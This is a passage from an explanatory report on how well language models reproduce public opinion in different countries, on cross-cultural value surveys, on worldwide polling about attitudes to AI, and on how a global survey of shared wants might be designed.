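Total variation can also mislead when the answers have an order, as Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) explain in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that predicts "a fair amount" for everyone is 100 points off, and so is a model that predicts "not at all", although the first is closer. Santurkar and her co-authors therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move. On a four-point scale, the first model is one step away and the second is three. Their score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, so the first model scores 0.67 and the second scores 0.

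### Which countries do language models match best?

In 2010, Joseph Henrich and two colleagues argued that psychology had a similar problem, because psychologists had been making claims about human nature from studies of people in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. These people were often unusual by world standards. Henrich later worked with Mohammad Atari and others on "Which Humans?" (2023), which compared a GPT model's answers with those of people in many countries. The more culturally distant a country was from the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people.

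Early language models matched public opinion poorly even within the United States. Santurkar and her co-authors gave nine models 1,498 questions from American opinion polls and compared their answers with those of 60 demographic groups. On most topics, the models' answers matched the American public's about as closely as Democrats' answers match Republicans' on climate change. Training on human feedback seemed to make this worse, and moved the answers towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. All the models were a poor match for Mormons, widowed people and people over 65. One model's answers expressed approval of President Biden more than 99% of the time, a higher rate than in any sizeable group of Americans.

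Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, did the same for the world. They collected 2,556 questions from two international surveys into a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA, and put them to a model Anthropic had trained mainly on English text and on feedback mostly from North Americans. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and parts of Europe and South America. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. About 41% of Americans chose that answer, as did 49% of people in Turkey and 83% of Russians. The model's figure was about 40 points too low even for the United States, its closest match, and about 82 points too low for Russia.

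Those models are now old. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on 160 World Values Survey questions across 59 countries. They gave each model a person's country and two other characteristics, such as age and education, then compared the probabilities it gave each answer with the answers of real people who fitted the description. The models were more accurate for Australia, North America and Europe than for Middle Eastern countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. For most models, accuracy rose with a country's income, internet use and quality of government. These correlations don't show which of the three, if any, affects accuracy.

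GLM-4-9B, the most accurate of the nine models, was particularly inaccurate for Iraq. More than 95% of Iraqis said they trusted their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans. The model predicted around 40% for both. On more than half of the questions, its predictions for Iraq were closer to Americans' answers than to Iraqis'.

Overall, the differences between countries were smaller than the Iraqi example suggests. GLM-4-9B scored 0.739 on average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, with a standard deviation between countries of only about 0.036. Some of the measured error may also come from the survey, because Jian and colleagues kept any group with more than 10 respondents. When 11 people split about evenly, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way. The nine models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may well do better. The 25-point gap in the accuracy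 example above is more extreme than these averages but less extreme than the worst individual questions.

The language of the question can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Asked to choose between freedom and security, 90% of Jordanians chose security and 70% of Americans chose freedom. When Qwen2.5-72B, a large model, answered for Jordanians in English, it gave freedom a probability of 100%. When the researchers asked in Arabic, it gave security 79.2%, which cut the error from 90 points to about 11. This is an improvement on 2023, when Durmus and colleagues asked their model questions in Russian and still got answers closer to American and Canadian opinion than to Russian. But asking in the local language doesn't reliably help, since the two newer Llama models that Jian and colleagues tested became less accurate for Arabic-speaking countries when asked in Arabic.

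More training can help too. PLURAL used language models to turn the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 comparisons. Each comparison has a realistic request for advice, a reply that fits the person's stated values, and a plausible reply that doesn't. PLURAL then trained a small model separately for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and tested it on everyday dilemmas. Training reduced the model's error against each country's GLOBE profile by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the original model the user's country reduced the error by at most 6.3%.

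In a blind test, Indian evaluators picked the trained model's reply as more typical of their country's values 72% of the time, and Japanese evaluators 71%. In Brazil it was 58%, which could have been chance. But the five trained models remained much more alike than the five countries are. They kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles, or 30% with a different training method. A developer who looked only at the falling errors could easily miss this. The GLOBE profiles also come from managers, so a closer match to a country's profile isn't necessarily a closer match to its population.

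### Flattening and caricature

Simulated populations tend to be wrong in two ways. One is flattening, where the simulated people differ too little from one another. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that language models' answers are much less diverse than human ones and lean towards Western views even when the prompt names another country. The other is caricature, where the differences between groups are too large. Durmus and colleagues found an example with a question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians called it unacceptable and 42% called it acceptable. When asked to answer as someone from Russia, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "acceptable" a probability of 0.5%.

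Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured caricature across a set of questions, using four models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two surveys, the American General Social Survey and the World Values Survey in 63 countries. For each question, they calculated what share of the variation in answers is explained by group membership. If 55% of one group and 45% of an equally large group say yes, group membership explains 1% of the variation, because nearly all the disagreement is within the groups. If a model predicts 90% and 10%, group membership explains 64% of the variation in the predicted answers.

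Real models made mistakes of about that size. Among real Americans, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, but in one model's answers they explained about 67%. In the World Values Survey, people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. In a simulated population, they differed by 74 points. A government that relied on the simulation would wrongly think that people with different levels of education were deeply divided over welfare.

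These results can be consistent with Jian and colleagues' finding that a model made Iraq look too much like America, because flattening can cause caricature. Suppose researchers ask people in two countries to place themselves on a scale from 1 to 10. The real answers range from 1 to 10 in both countries, with an average of 6 in the first and 5 in the second. A model that answers 6 for everyone in the first country and 5 for everyone in the second gets both averages right. But it removes all disagreement within each country, so country explains all of the variation. The share of people scoring above 5 would be 100% in the first country and 0% in the second. The model's answers would still be a caricature if it also pulled the two averages closer together.

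The paper on calibrated value personas offers a partial remedy. Its method describes simulated people using value profiles observed among real people in the target population, rather than by nationality. It then spreads out the simulated answers without changing their average, so the row of identical sixes becomes a mix of fours, sixes and eights. This improved the match with human answers, but researchers need to know how much real people disagree in order to set the right spread.

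### How well can models predict one person?

Chen and colleagues also compared the language models with a simple table, built from half of the people in each survey, that listed the most common answer for each combination of characteristics, such as age, sex, education and country. They used the table and the models to predict the other half's answers. On the American survey the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best language model only tied with it. On the World Values Survey the table was right about 39% of the time and the models between 17% and 28%. Giving partial credit for near misses didn't change the result.

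The comparison somewhat favoured the table. For the World Values Survey, the table summarised tens of thousands of people's answers to the same questions used in the test, while the models had only a description of each person. But that advantage is a good reason to run surveys, since a plain table of real answers beat all four language models. Using a larger model didn't help much. Sonnet, the more capable of the two Claude models, exaggerated the differences between groups more than Haiku did. Newer systems may have improved, but these results give no reason to assume that models will improve just by becoming more capable.

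The interview-based digital twins described earlier are still the best support for the individual claim. Chen and colleagues' work doesn't contradict that result, because they gave their models only demographic information. But the twins did well on an American survey, which doesn't show how well a twin of a grandmother in rural Iraq would do, even after an equally long interview.

### Why can't synthetic respondents replace the survey?

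A synthetic respondent is a language model that answers a survey in place of a person. A national survey can take months and a great deal of money, while a model can produce thousands of answers in an afternoon. Some of the totals are also fairly accurate. When Chen and colleagues asked for the probability of each answer instead of a single choice, Sonnet's predictions for the World Values Survey had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.037 from the human answers, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. They considered this reasonable. For comparison, predicting an 80/20 split when the true split is 60/40 gives a divergence of about 0.035, so a low score can still mean an error of 20 percentage points.

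A model's predictions about what people want have to be checked. Suppose a model predicts that 80% of Zimbabweans would rather keep a frail parent at home. To find out whether that is right, researchers have to ask Zimbabweans, and once they have asked enough of them, they no longer need the prediction. Generating more synthetic answers narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct the model's bias. If the model is 20 points off, a million synthetic answers will still be 20 points off, while a random sample of 400 real people usually gives a figure within about 5 points of the truth.

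A model that is accurate in countries with surveys may be less accurate in countries without them. Jian and colleagues found larger errors in poorer countries with less internet use, and countries without good surveys are probably more like those than like Australia. Similarly, a model that is accurate on old questions may be less accurate on new ones. Its training data may include the published results of old surveys, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, but no results exist for a question that nobody has asked.

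Much of the recent progress has come from giving models more real answers. Jian and colleagues gave their models the same group's answers to three related survey questions, which nearly halved the unevenness between countries for GLM-4-9B. The PLURAL team found that, with the same number of training examples for India, data based on invented personas reduced the error by 7.0%, while data based on survey answers reduced it by 18.1%. Both results suggest models can make a survey more useful, for example by estimating a country's answers to a question that it skipped. Researchers can check such estimates by hiding some real answers from the model and measuring how well it predicts them.

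Models could also help pretest questions before the real survey, a use Chen and colleagues list among those already proposed. A model can go through a draft questionnaire in minutes and may reveal that two answers overlap, or that a question about care homes makes no sense to someone whose parents have died. Mistakes at this stage do little harm as long as researchers still try the questions on people before paying for thousands of interviews. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answers to questions from the World Values Survey, Sonnet changed 14% of its predictions and Haiku 23%. So if a draft question produces different results when its answers are reordered, the cause may be the model and not the wording. A model is also a poor guide to whether a woman in a village outside Harare will find a question rude, or will answer it differently because her mother-in-law is in the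 room.

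## How much do people in different societies want the same things?

Researchers have already surveyed people in dozens of countries about their values and, more recently, about AI. People around the world give strikingly similar answers when asked which values matter to them. Their answers differ more when they have to choose between two things they value, or decide what one of those values requires.

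### Which values do people rank highest?

In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared how people in different nations rank ten broad values. Participants rated more than fifty items, such as honesty, wealth and obedience, as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 (opposed) to 7 (supremely important). Schwartz and Bardi grouped the items into the ten values and calculated an average ranking for each sample.

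Three values consistently ranked highest: benevolence (care for the people one is close to), self-direction (independent thought and action) and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare and for nature). Power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest. This pattern appeared in representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, and again among schoolteachers in 56 nations and college students in 54. In 83% of the samples, the ranking correlated at least 0.80 with the common ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

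That is impressive agreement, but a correlation of 0.80 leaves more room for difference than it seems. If a society swapped the first and fifth of its ten values, its new ranking would still have a rank correlation of 0.81 with the original. Each ranking is also an average. If half of a country puts tradition first and the other half puts it last, tradition ends up in the middle, where hardly anyone put it.

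The anthropologists Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse used written records instead of questionnaires for *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They searched ethnographies (anthropologists' descriptions of how people live) from 60 societies around the world for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire someone who stole openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of anyone.

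It would therefore be surprising to find a society that thinks helping relatives is wrong. This is probably the best existing evidence for anything like a shared moral want. But many of the ethnographies didn't mention all seven behaviours, and a missing judgment could mean either that people had no such rule or that the anthropologist didn't record it. A positive judgment also doesn't establish how much help a relative is owed or what should happen when two rules conflict. In the care home case, the father wants to go, so his daughter can't both defer to him and help him in the usual way, by looking after him herself as she feels she ought to.

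### How can people agree on values but disagree about cases?

People can rate every value highly on a questionnaire about values, because they can call both safety and family togetherness important without choosing between them. A decision usually means giving up some of one to get more of the other, so two people who rank their values in the same order can still make opposite choices if they differ in how much more important one value is to them.

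Suppose two daughters are deciding whether their father should move to a care home or stay with family, and both care more about his safety than about keeping the family together. On a scale from 0 to 10, they agree that the home scores 9 for safety and 3 for togetherness, and that staying with family scores 5 and 9. The first daughter gives safety 70% of the weight, so the home scores 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2 and staying scores 6.2. The second gives safety 55% of the weight, so the home scores 6.3 and staying scores 6.8. If a survey asked them only to rank safety and togetherness, they would give the same answer, even though only the first would choose the home.

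People can also agree on a value but disagree about the facts, such as whether the staff are kind, or they may understand the value differently. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale give an example from the Global AI Dialogues, a study of what ordinary people in Nigeria, Germany and Japan want from AI. Participants in all three countries wanted AI in education to be accessible. The Nigerians took this to be about the quality of the AI's output, while the Germans and Japanese took it to mean adapting to each learner.

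The best-known study of specific cases is *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018). Visitors to a website chose who should die in scenarios where a self-driving car's brakes had failed. The scenarios varied in nine ways, including how many people were on each side, how old they were, and whether they were crossing the road legally. The study collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

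People worldwide strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When the two groups differed in age, people saved the younger one about three times in four. The researchers then had a computer group 130 countries by their average scores on nine preferences. This produced three large clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan. The preference for saving humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster, which includes much of Latin America.

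These clusters are easy to overinterpret. The method sorts countries into groups even if they differ only gradually, and a cluster that contains both Japan and Pakistan can't be a very good guide to either. The sample was also limited to people who found the website and wanted to play, and they were disproportionately young, male and well educated. The results are still informative because the broad preferences were similar in most countries but varied in strength. The two daughters chose differently because their preferences differed in this way.

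### How much of the variation lies between countries?

The share of variation that group membership explains, which Chen and colleagues used to detect caricature, can also show how much nationality has to do with people's answers. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and total variance is the variance between countries plus the variance among people within them. The between-country share is therefore:

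between-country variance / total variance

Suppose people in two countries of equal size rate the importance of tradition from 1 to 10. The national averages are 6 and 5, so each is half a point from the overall mean, and the variance between countries is 0.5² = 0.25. If answers within each country have a standard deviation of 2, the variance within countries is 4. Differences between the countries then account for 0.25 / (0.25 + 4), or about 6%, of the total variance, and differences among people in the same country account for the rest.

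Real shares are often about this size. For *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), Armin Falk and colleagues surveyed about 80,000 people in 76 countries that contain roughly 90% of the world's population. They measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, willingness to return favours, and willingness to punish unfair treatment. To measure patience, for example, they asked people to choose between a sum of money today and a larger sum in a year. The team had tested questions on German students and kept the ones that best predicted how the students behaved when real money was at stake. The between-country share ranged from about 7% for punishing unfairness to about 13.5% for patience.

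Attitudes to AI seem to follow the same pattern. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, October 2026) reports results from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), in which research institutes in many countries ask the same questions. About 42,000 adults in 29 countries said how worried they were that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years. They also said how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car and having a robot operate on them. On average, about 60% were worried about jobs, 57% were uncomfortable with driverless cars, and about half were uncomfortable with robotic surgery. Only about 5 to 7% of the variation in these attitudes was between countries.

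The countries still differed a lot. About 43% of people in Finland were worried about jobs, compared with about 82% in the Philippines. But if those were the only two countries in the survey, and had equal populations, the between-country share would still be just 16%, because knowing which country someone is from would leave a lot of uncertainty about whether they are worried. Bautista and colleagues calculated their shares with a model that uses odds instead of percentages. In such a model, if 60% of people are worried in an average country, a 7% share means that about two-thirds of countries should fall between 48% and 71%. So even when the share is small, countries can differ enough to matter to any company or government.

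A small share of variation between countries also doesn't mean that people agree. If every country were split 50–50 over care homes, none of the variation would be between countries, yet people still wouldn't want the same thing. The ISSP result counts against giving an AI one set of defaults per country, since most of the people who disagree with a default would live in the country it was made for.

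### Why might the share be larger for other values?

The 5 to 7% comes from three questions about technology. People in many of these countries use similar technology and worry about similar jobs, whereas their religious and political institutions may have been different for centuries. In the World Values Survey, 90% of Jordanians chose security over freedom, while 70% of Americans chose freedom. If the two countries had equal populations, about 38% of the variation in their answers would be between countries, more than twice the share for Finland and the Philippines on jobs. Jordan and the United States are an extreme pair on that question, so 38% is far from typical, but it shows that the share can depend heavily on which value people are asked about.

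The share also depends on which countries take part. Of the 29 in the ISSP data, 19 are in Europe and only one, South Africa, is in Africa. Adding countries less like the others would tend to raise the share.

Careless answers lower the measured share of variation that lies between countries. If someone picks 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 but would have picked 7 the next morning, the difference counts as variation within the country. Suppose the measured share is 7%, but half of the variation within countries is noise like this. Without the noise, the share would be 7 / (7 + 46.5), or about 13%. Noise affects a single question more than an average of many questions.

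The institutes collected the ISSP data between late 2022 and early 2026, while public awareness of AI was growing very quickly, so some of the apparent differences between countries may also come from when each country was surveyed.

### What do people want from AI?

The largest attempt to ask about wants directly is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. During one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with an account on its chatbot, Claude, to an interview conducted by a version of Claude. The 80,508 participants came from 159 countries and were interviewed in 70 languages. The interviewer asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, then asked follow-up questions based on their answers. Claude then sorted each person's answer into one main category.

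| What people most wanted from AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Professional excellence: less routine work and more meaningful work | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation: growth, wellbeing or companionship | 13.7% |
| Life management: help with schedules and mental burdens | 13.5% |
| Time freedom: more time for family, hobbies and rest | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation: progress on disease, poverty and similar problems | 9.4% |
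| Entrepreneurship: starting or growing a business | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% |

No category comes close to a majority, so at this level of detail there is no want that nearly everyone puts first. People may agree more about their underlying wants. Many began by talking about productivity but gave a different answer when the interviewer asked what it would make possible. Someone who wanted AI to handle their email turned out to want more time with their family, and an office worker in Colombia was pleased to have cooked with their mother instead of finishing tasks. Anthropic concludes that most of the categories reflect a desire to live better and not simply work faster.

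That is plausible, but vaguer descriptions make agreement easier to find. Nearly everyone wants to live better, but this alone gives an AI little guidance on how to help them. The follow-up question also encourages answers that sound good. Someone asked what they hope to gain from faster email may say "time with my family" because it sounds much nicer than "more email".

The regional differences are moderate and often make sense. Entrepreneurship was a more popular want in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East, and Latin America and the Caribbean, where people described AI as a way to start a business without investors or staff. Learning was the main want of 14% of people in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, compared with 8% worldwide. People in North America and Oceania were especially likely to want help managing their lives. East Asia had the highest shares for personal transformation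 (19%) and financial independence (15%), and people there often connected money with duties to their families. One Korean user, for example, wanted money to pay for their parents' retirement. A developer who saw only the label "financial independence" might not guess that it could include looking after one's parents.

People's worries also varied by region. About 17% of Western Europeans mentioned surveillance and privacy, compared with 7% of East Asians. East Asians were more likely to worry about losing the ability to think for themselves. But unreliability, jobs and the loss of human autonomy were at or near the top of the list of worries in nearly every region.

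### How far can the Anthropic interviews be trusted?

About 23,000 of the participants (29%) were in North America, which has about 5% of the world's people, and only about 2,000 (2.5%) were in sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 15%. This imbalance has a fairly small effect on the results. South Asia, for example, has roughly a quarter of the world's population but supplied only 6% of the interviews, and giving South Asians their proper weight would raise the worldwide figure for learning only from 8.4% to about 9.3%.

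The more serious problem is that all of the participants already used Claude and volunteered to talk about it, which weighting can't fix. Counting a Nigerian software developer's answers ten times won't reveal what a Nigerian farmer who has never seen a chatbot wants. Cave reports in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* that a median of 57% of people across 37 countries had never tried AI when Gallup polled them in 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that its participants had already found enough value in AI to keep using it, and that asking about hopes before concerns may have encouraged positive answers.

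Claude's sorting of the answers is another source of uncertainty. When Claude classified people's answers to the question about concerns, 26.7% were worried about unreliability. When it looked for the topic anywhere in the interview, the figure was 37%. Both numbers may be right, but either one alone could mislead a reader about how common the worry is. Small differences in the table, such as 13.7% against 13.5%, mean very little.

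Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study of 1,500 written answers gives some idea of how reliable this kind of sorting is. Two people independently labeled a sample of the answers, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.49. Kappa is 0 if two people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. A language model and one of the people scored 0.55 on the same sample. So the model agreed with that person about as well as the second person did, but people disagree quite often about which value an answer expresses. The model also tended to find more values in each answer than the person did.

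### Do people want an AI to behave in the same way?

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's participants answered a narrower question, about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was requested by 49% of them, and no other value by more than a quarter. Those who requested it meant several things by it, some of them incompatible. For example, an AI that defers to expert consensus will disappoint someone who wants the unpopular views that experts reject.

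Some traits divided people. Of the roughly 15% of participants who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. One person asked for "a false compassion" even though AI has no feelings, while others found the idea creepy. Guardrails were also controversial. Of the 11% who mentioned them, 65% were in favour and 23% against. People agreed more about what an AI shouldn't do. About 18% said that it shouldn't be biased or try to influence its users, and only 1% said it should. But among those who complained about bias, some objected to a Eurocentric viewpoint and others to a "woke" one.

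The 85% who didn't mention human-likeness may still care about it. Participants wrote about 40 words each, and most people wouldn't think to ask for something they already had. Answers also depend on the question. Nobody in this study asked for wealth, even though almost 10% of Anthropic's interviewees wanted financial independence most. This is most likely because this study's question was about how an AI should behave, while Anthropic's was about what it should achieve.

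People may also not always choose what they ask for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the participants' conversations with AI models and found 12 answers that made factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the participant preferred the answer with the most mistakes. These participants probably didn't notice the mistakes. If so, they meant it when they said they wanted truth, but their choices didn't reflect that.

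People's requests differed somewhat by region. After adjusting for other characteristics, Latin Americans were about 13 percentage points less likely to request truthfulness, and people in Germanic Europe were about 21 points more likely to request prudence, such as admitting uncertainty. These comparisons were exploratory, though, and Brazilians who do online tasks in English may not be typical of Brazil.

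### Do people feel good about AI?

In September 2026, Gallup and Pew Research Center each published a survey of 37 countries, though not the same 37, and their results seem to give opposite answers. Gallup found that more people expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Pew found that a median of 37% across countries were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 41% were equally concerned and excited. The median share who were more excited than concerned was 14% in high-income countries and 13% in middle-income ones. Pew names Israel as the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

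(South Korea is close. About 61% of South Koreans were equally concerned and excited and 21% were mainly excited, which leaves at most 18% who were mainly concerned. Pew presumably treats a gap of three points as a tie.)

The choice of countries explains some of the gap. Gallup's 37 countries include China and Vietnam, where over 90% of people expected AI to improve daily life, and Pew's include neither. But at least eleven countries took part in both surveys. The United States was negative in both, and Israel was positive in both. The choice of countries can't explain the different results in the other nine (Bangladesh, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Colombia, Mexico, the Netherlands, Nigeria and Singapore), where Gallup found positive feelings ahead but Pew didn't find excitement ahead.

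### How far does the wording explain the gap?

The two organisations asked quite different questions. In the American version of its questionnaire, Pew Research Center (2026) had respondents weigh excitement against concern by asking whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited", or equally both.

Gallup drafted a similar question, which asked whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried about the future, but dropped it because many people in trial interviews refused to choose. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes these interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. One woman in India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup instead asked a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling. On average, 72% of people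 felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41% felt worried, sad or angry. Those figures add up to 113%, so at least 13% must have had feelings of both kinds.

Other surveys also find that people are often both hopeful and worried about AI. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 68% of people surveyed in 47 countries were optimistic and 61% were worried, so at least 29% were both. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) describes excitement and nervousness as nearly equal worldwide, and often felt by the same people. In Anthropic's interviews, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

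Mixed feelings don't explain the whole gap between Gallup's and Pew's results, even if Gallup counted people with mixed feelings on both sides and Pew put them in the middle. If *b*% of people have feelings of both kinds, then (72 − *b*)% have only positive feelings and (41 − *b*)% have only negative ones. The difference is 31 points whatever *b* is, so if everyone with mixed feelings moved to the middle, people with only positive feelings would still far outnumber those with only negative ones.

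The choice of words probably matters more. Gallup counts curiosity as a positive feeling, but a person can be very curious about something that alarms them, and in Pew's survey they could only express that curiosity by calling themselves excited. "Concerned" also seems milder than Gallup's three negative words. Roughly 78% of people in Pew's survey were at least as concerned as excited, nearly twice the share who told Gallup that they were worried, sad or angry. Many people must therefore be willing to call themselves concerned without feeling any of those three emotions. The daughter might say she was concerned about an AI's advice on care homes just because she intended to check it.

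The surveys also asked about slightly different subjects. Pew asked about the *increased* use of AI, and someone can like the chatbot they have without wanting AI to be used more. Answers also depend on whether the question is about the respondent or their country. Among people aware of AI in Gallup's survey, majorities in 25 countries expected it to improve their own lives, but majorities in only 18 expected it to be good for their country.

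Gallup also asked about feelings only if people had heard of AI, while Pew asked everyone. In Malawi, only 12% of people had heard of AI, according to Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), so Gallup's figures for feelings there describe a small minority. In most countries this can't be the main explanation, because a median of 81% of people had heard of AI. If 72% of them had positive feelings and 41% had negative ones, that would be about 58% and 33% of all adults. Even if all of the remaining 19% felt negative about AI, the negative total would reach only 52%, still below the positive total.

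Pew's own data are consistent with this. Among Germans who had heard a lot about AI, 26% were mainly concerned and 15% mainly excited. Among those who had heard little or nothing, the figures were 41% and 8%. Leaving out the less informed Germans makes the results more favorable to AI, but more of those who remain are still mainly concerned than mainly excited.

Wording probably explains most of the disagreement between Gallup and Pew in the nine countries both surveyed, and the words for the feelings probably matter more than the exclusion of people who hadn't heard of AI. Nobody can say exactly how much each difference contributes, because the surveys also differed in their samples and dates. A polling company could find out by asking a random half of one sample Gallup's questions and the other half Pew's. It would have to do this in several languages, because the Portuguese word for "concerned"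 may be stronger or weaker than the English one, a problem of measurement invariance.

Comparisons between countries are more consistent across surveys than the levels of concern within each country. In Gallup's survey, seven rich Western countries dominated the list of the most worried. Pew Research Center found that a median of 40% of people were mainly concerned in high-income countries, compared with 31% in middle-income ones. A developer could fairly conclude from either survey that Americans are unusually wary of AI. But whether most Canadians feel good about AI would depend on the survey, and an AI that had learned to predict one survey's answers perfectly could be badly wrong about the other's.

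## What would a global survey of shared wants involve?

Researchers who wanted to find out which wants nearly everyone shares could learn from existing surveys. The polling company Gallup has run its World Poll since 2005, and academics have run the World Values Survey since 1981. Neither has this purpose, but both show how to question people in dozens of countries and what can go wrong.

### Who would take part?

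The World Poll covers more than 150 countries and areas, which contain over 98% of the world's adults, according to Gallup's *Worldwide Research Methodology and Codebook* (2026). Gallup counts anyone aged 15 or over as an adult. About a quarter of the world's people are younger, so 98% of adults is roughly three-quarters of everyone. The World Values Survey (2025) aims to reach more than 80 countries in its current round. Each national team must cover residents aged 18 to 85, whether or not they are citizens, according to the International Household Survey Network's survey catalogue.

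Both surveys exclude some people by design. Gallup interviews civilians in private households and leaves out people in institutions, dormitories and barracks. A survey about care homes that followed the same rules would miss everyone who lives in one. The father in the invented case could take part while he lived in his own house, but not after he moved into a care home. At 84, he will also soon be too old for the World Values Survey.

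Gallup also leaves out places where interviewers would be in danger, and places they can reach only on foot, by animal or by small boat. In India in 2023, it excluded the north-eastern states, Jammu and Kashmir, and some remote islands. Gallup puts these areas at less than 10% of the population, but in India that can still mean tens of millions of people. Gallup also misses people who don't speak the languages it interviews in. Its 2023 interviews in Singapore were in Chinese and English, but not in Malay or Tamil, the country's other official languages.

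Stateless people are eligible for the World Values Survey because they are residents. But someone without documents may be missing from the census that researchers use to draw the sample, and has good reason not to answer a stranger's questions. A survey of shared wants would need separate samples for such groups, probably with help from organisations they already trust.

Researchers can interview older children if their parents consent. For younger children, they would have to rely partly on caregivers, whose answers are weaker evidence, as the daughter's mistake about her father suggests. Nobody can interview future people. The best substitute is to look for wants that have stayed common across several generations, although a want that has lasted through forty years of surveys could still disappear.

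### How many people would researchers need?

For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 1,000 people who are evenly split, this comes to 3.1 percentage points. Halving it would take 4,000 people.

A simple random sample would send interviewers to 1,000 addresses scattered across the country, so for face-to-face surveys Gallup picks 100 to 125 small areas and usually interviews eight or ten people in each. To stop interviewers from choosing the houses that look friendliest, Gallup has them begin at a fixed address, stand with their back to the entrance, turn right and try every third household. A computer then picks one of the residents at random.

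Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so ten interviews in one village reveal less about a country than ten interviews spread across it. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) gives a formula for how much this clustering multiplies the variance:

1 + (*c* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *c* is the number of interviews in each area, and *ρ* measures how alike neighbours' answers are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' answers) to 1 (identical). With ten interviews per area and a *ρ* of 0.11, the variance doubles. The margin of error grows by a factor of √2, from 3.1 points to about 4.4, and the 1,000 interviews are only as informative as 500 from a simple random sample.

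Weighting widens the margin of error further. Once the interviewer has chosen a household, an adult who lives alone is certain to be picked, while each adult in a household of six has a one-in-six chance. Gallup therefore gives people in large households more weight. Gallup's *Worldwide Research Methodology* (2024) calculates the factor by which weighting multiplies the variance as *n* times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. If 500 people have a weight of 1 and 500 have a weight of 3, the factor is 1,000 × 5,000 / 2,000², or 1.25.

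The margins of error that Gallup publishes for each country account for weighting but not for clustering, so they are probably too narrow wherever it interviews people face to face. For India in 2023, it gives a margin of 2.1 points, from 3,009 interviews. If clustering multiplied the variance by 1.9, the figure Lloyd's Register Foundation uses as an illustration, the true margin would be about 2.9 points.

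Surveying 1,000 people in each of 140 countries would require 140,000 interviews. The World Risk Poll, a set of questions about safety that Lloyd's Register Foundation adds to Gallup's survey, reached that scale in 2025, with 143,459 interviews in 140 countries and territories.

Most of the 140,000 interviews are there so that researchers can judge each country separately. A survey that only had to estimate a worldwide percentage could be much smaller. India and China hold more than a third of the world's people, but with equal samples they would supply only 2,000 of the interviews. Weighting each country by its population makes the worldwide figure depend heavily on those 2,000, so the whole survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 14,000 people. Its margin of error would still be less than one point, or a little over one if clustering doubles the variance.

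### How would interviewers reach them?

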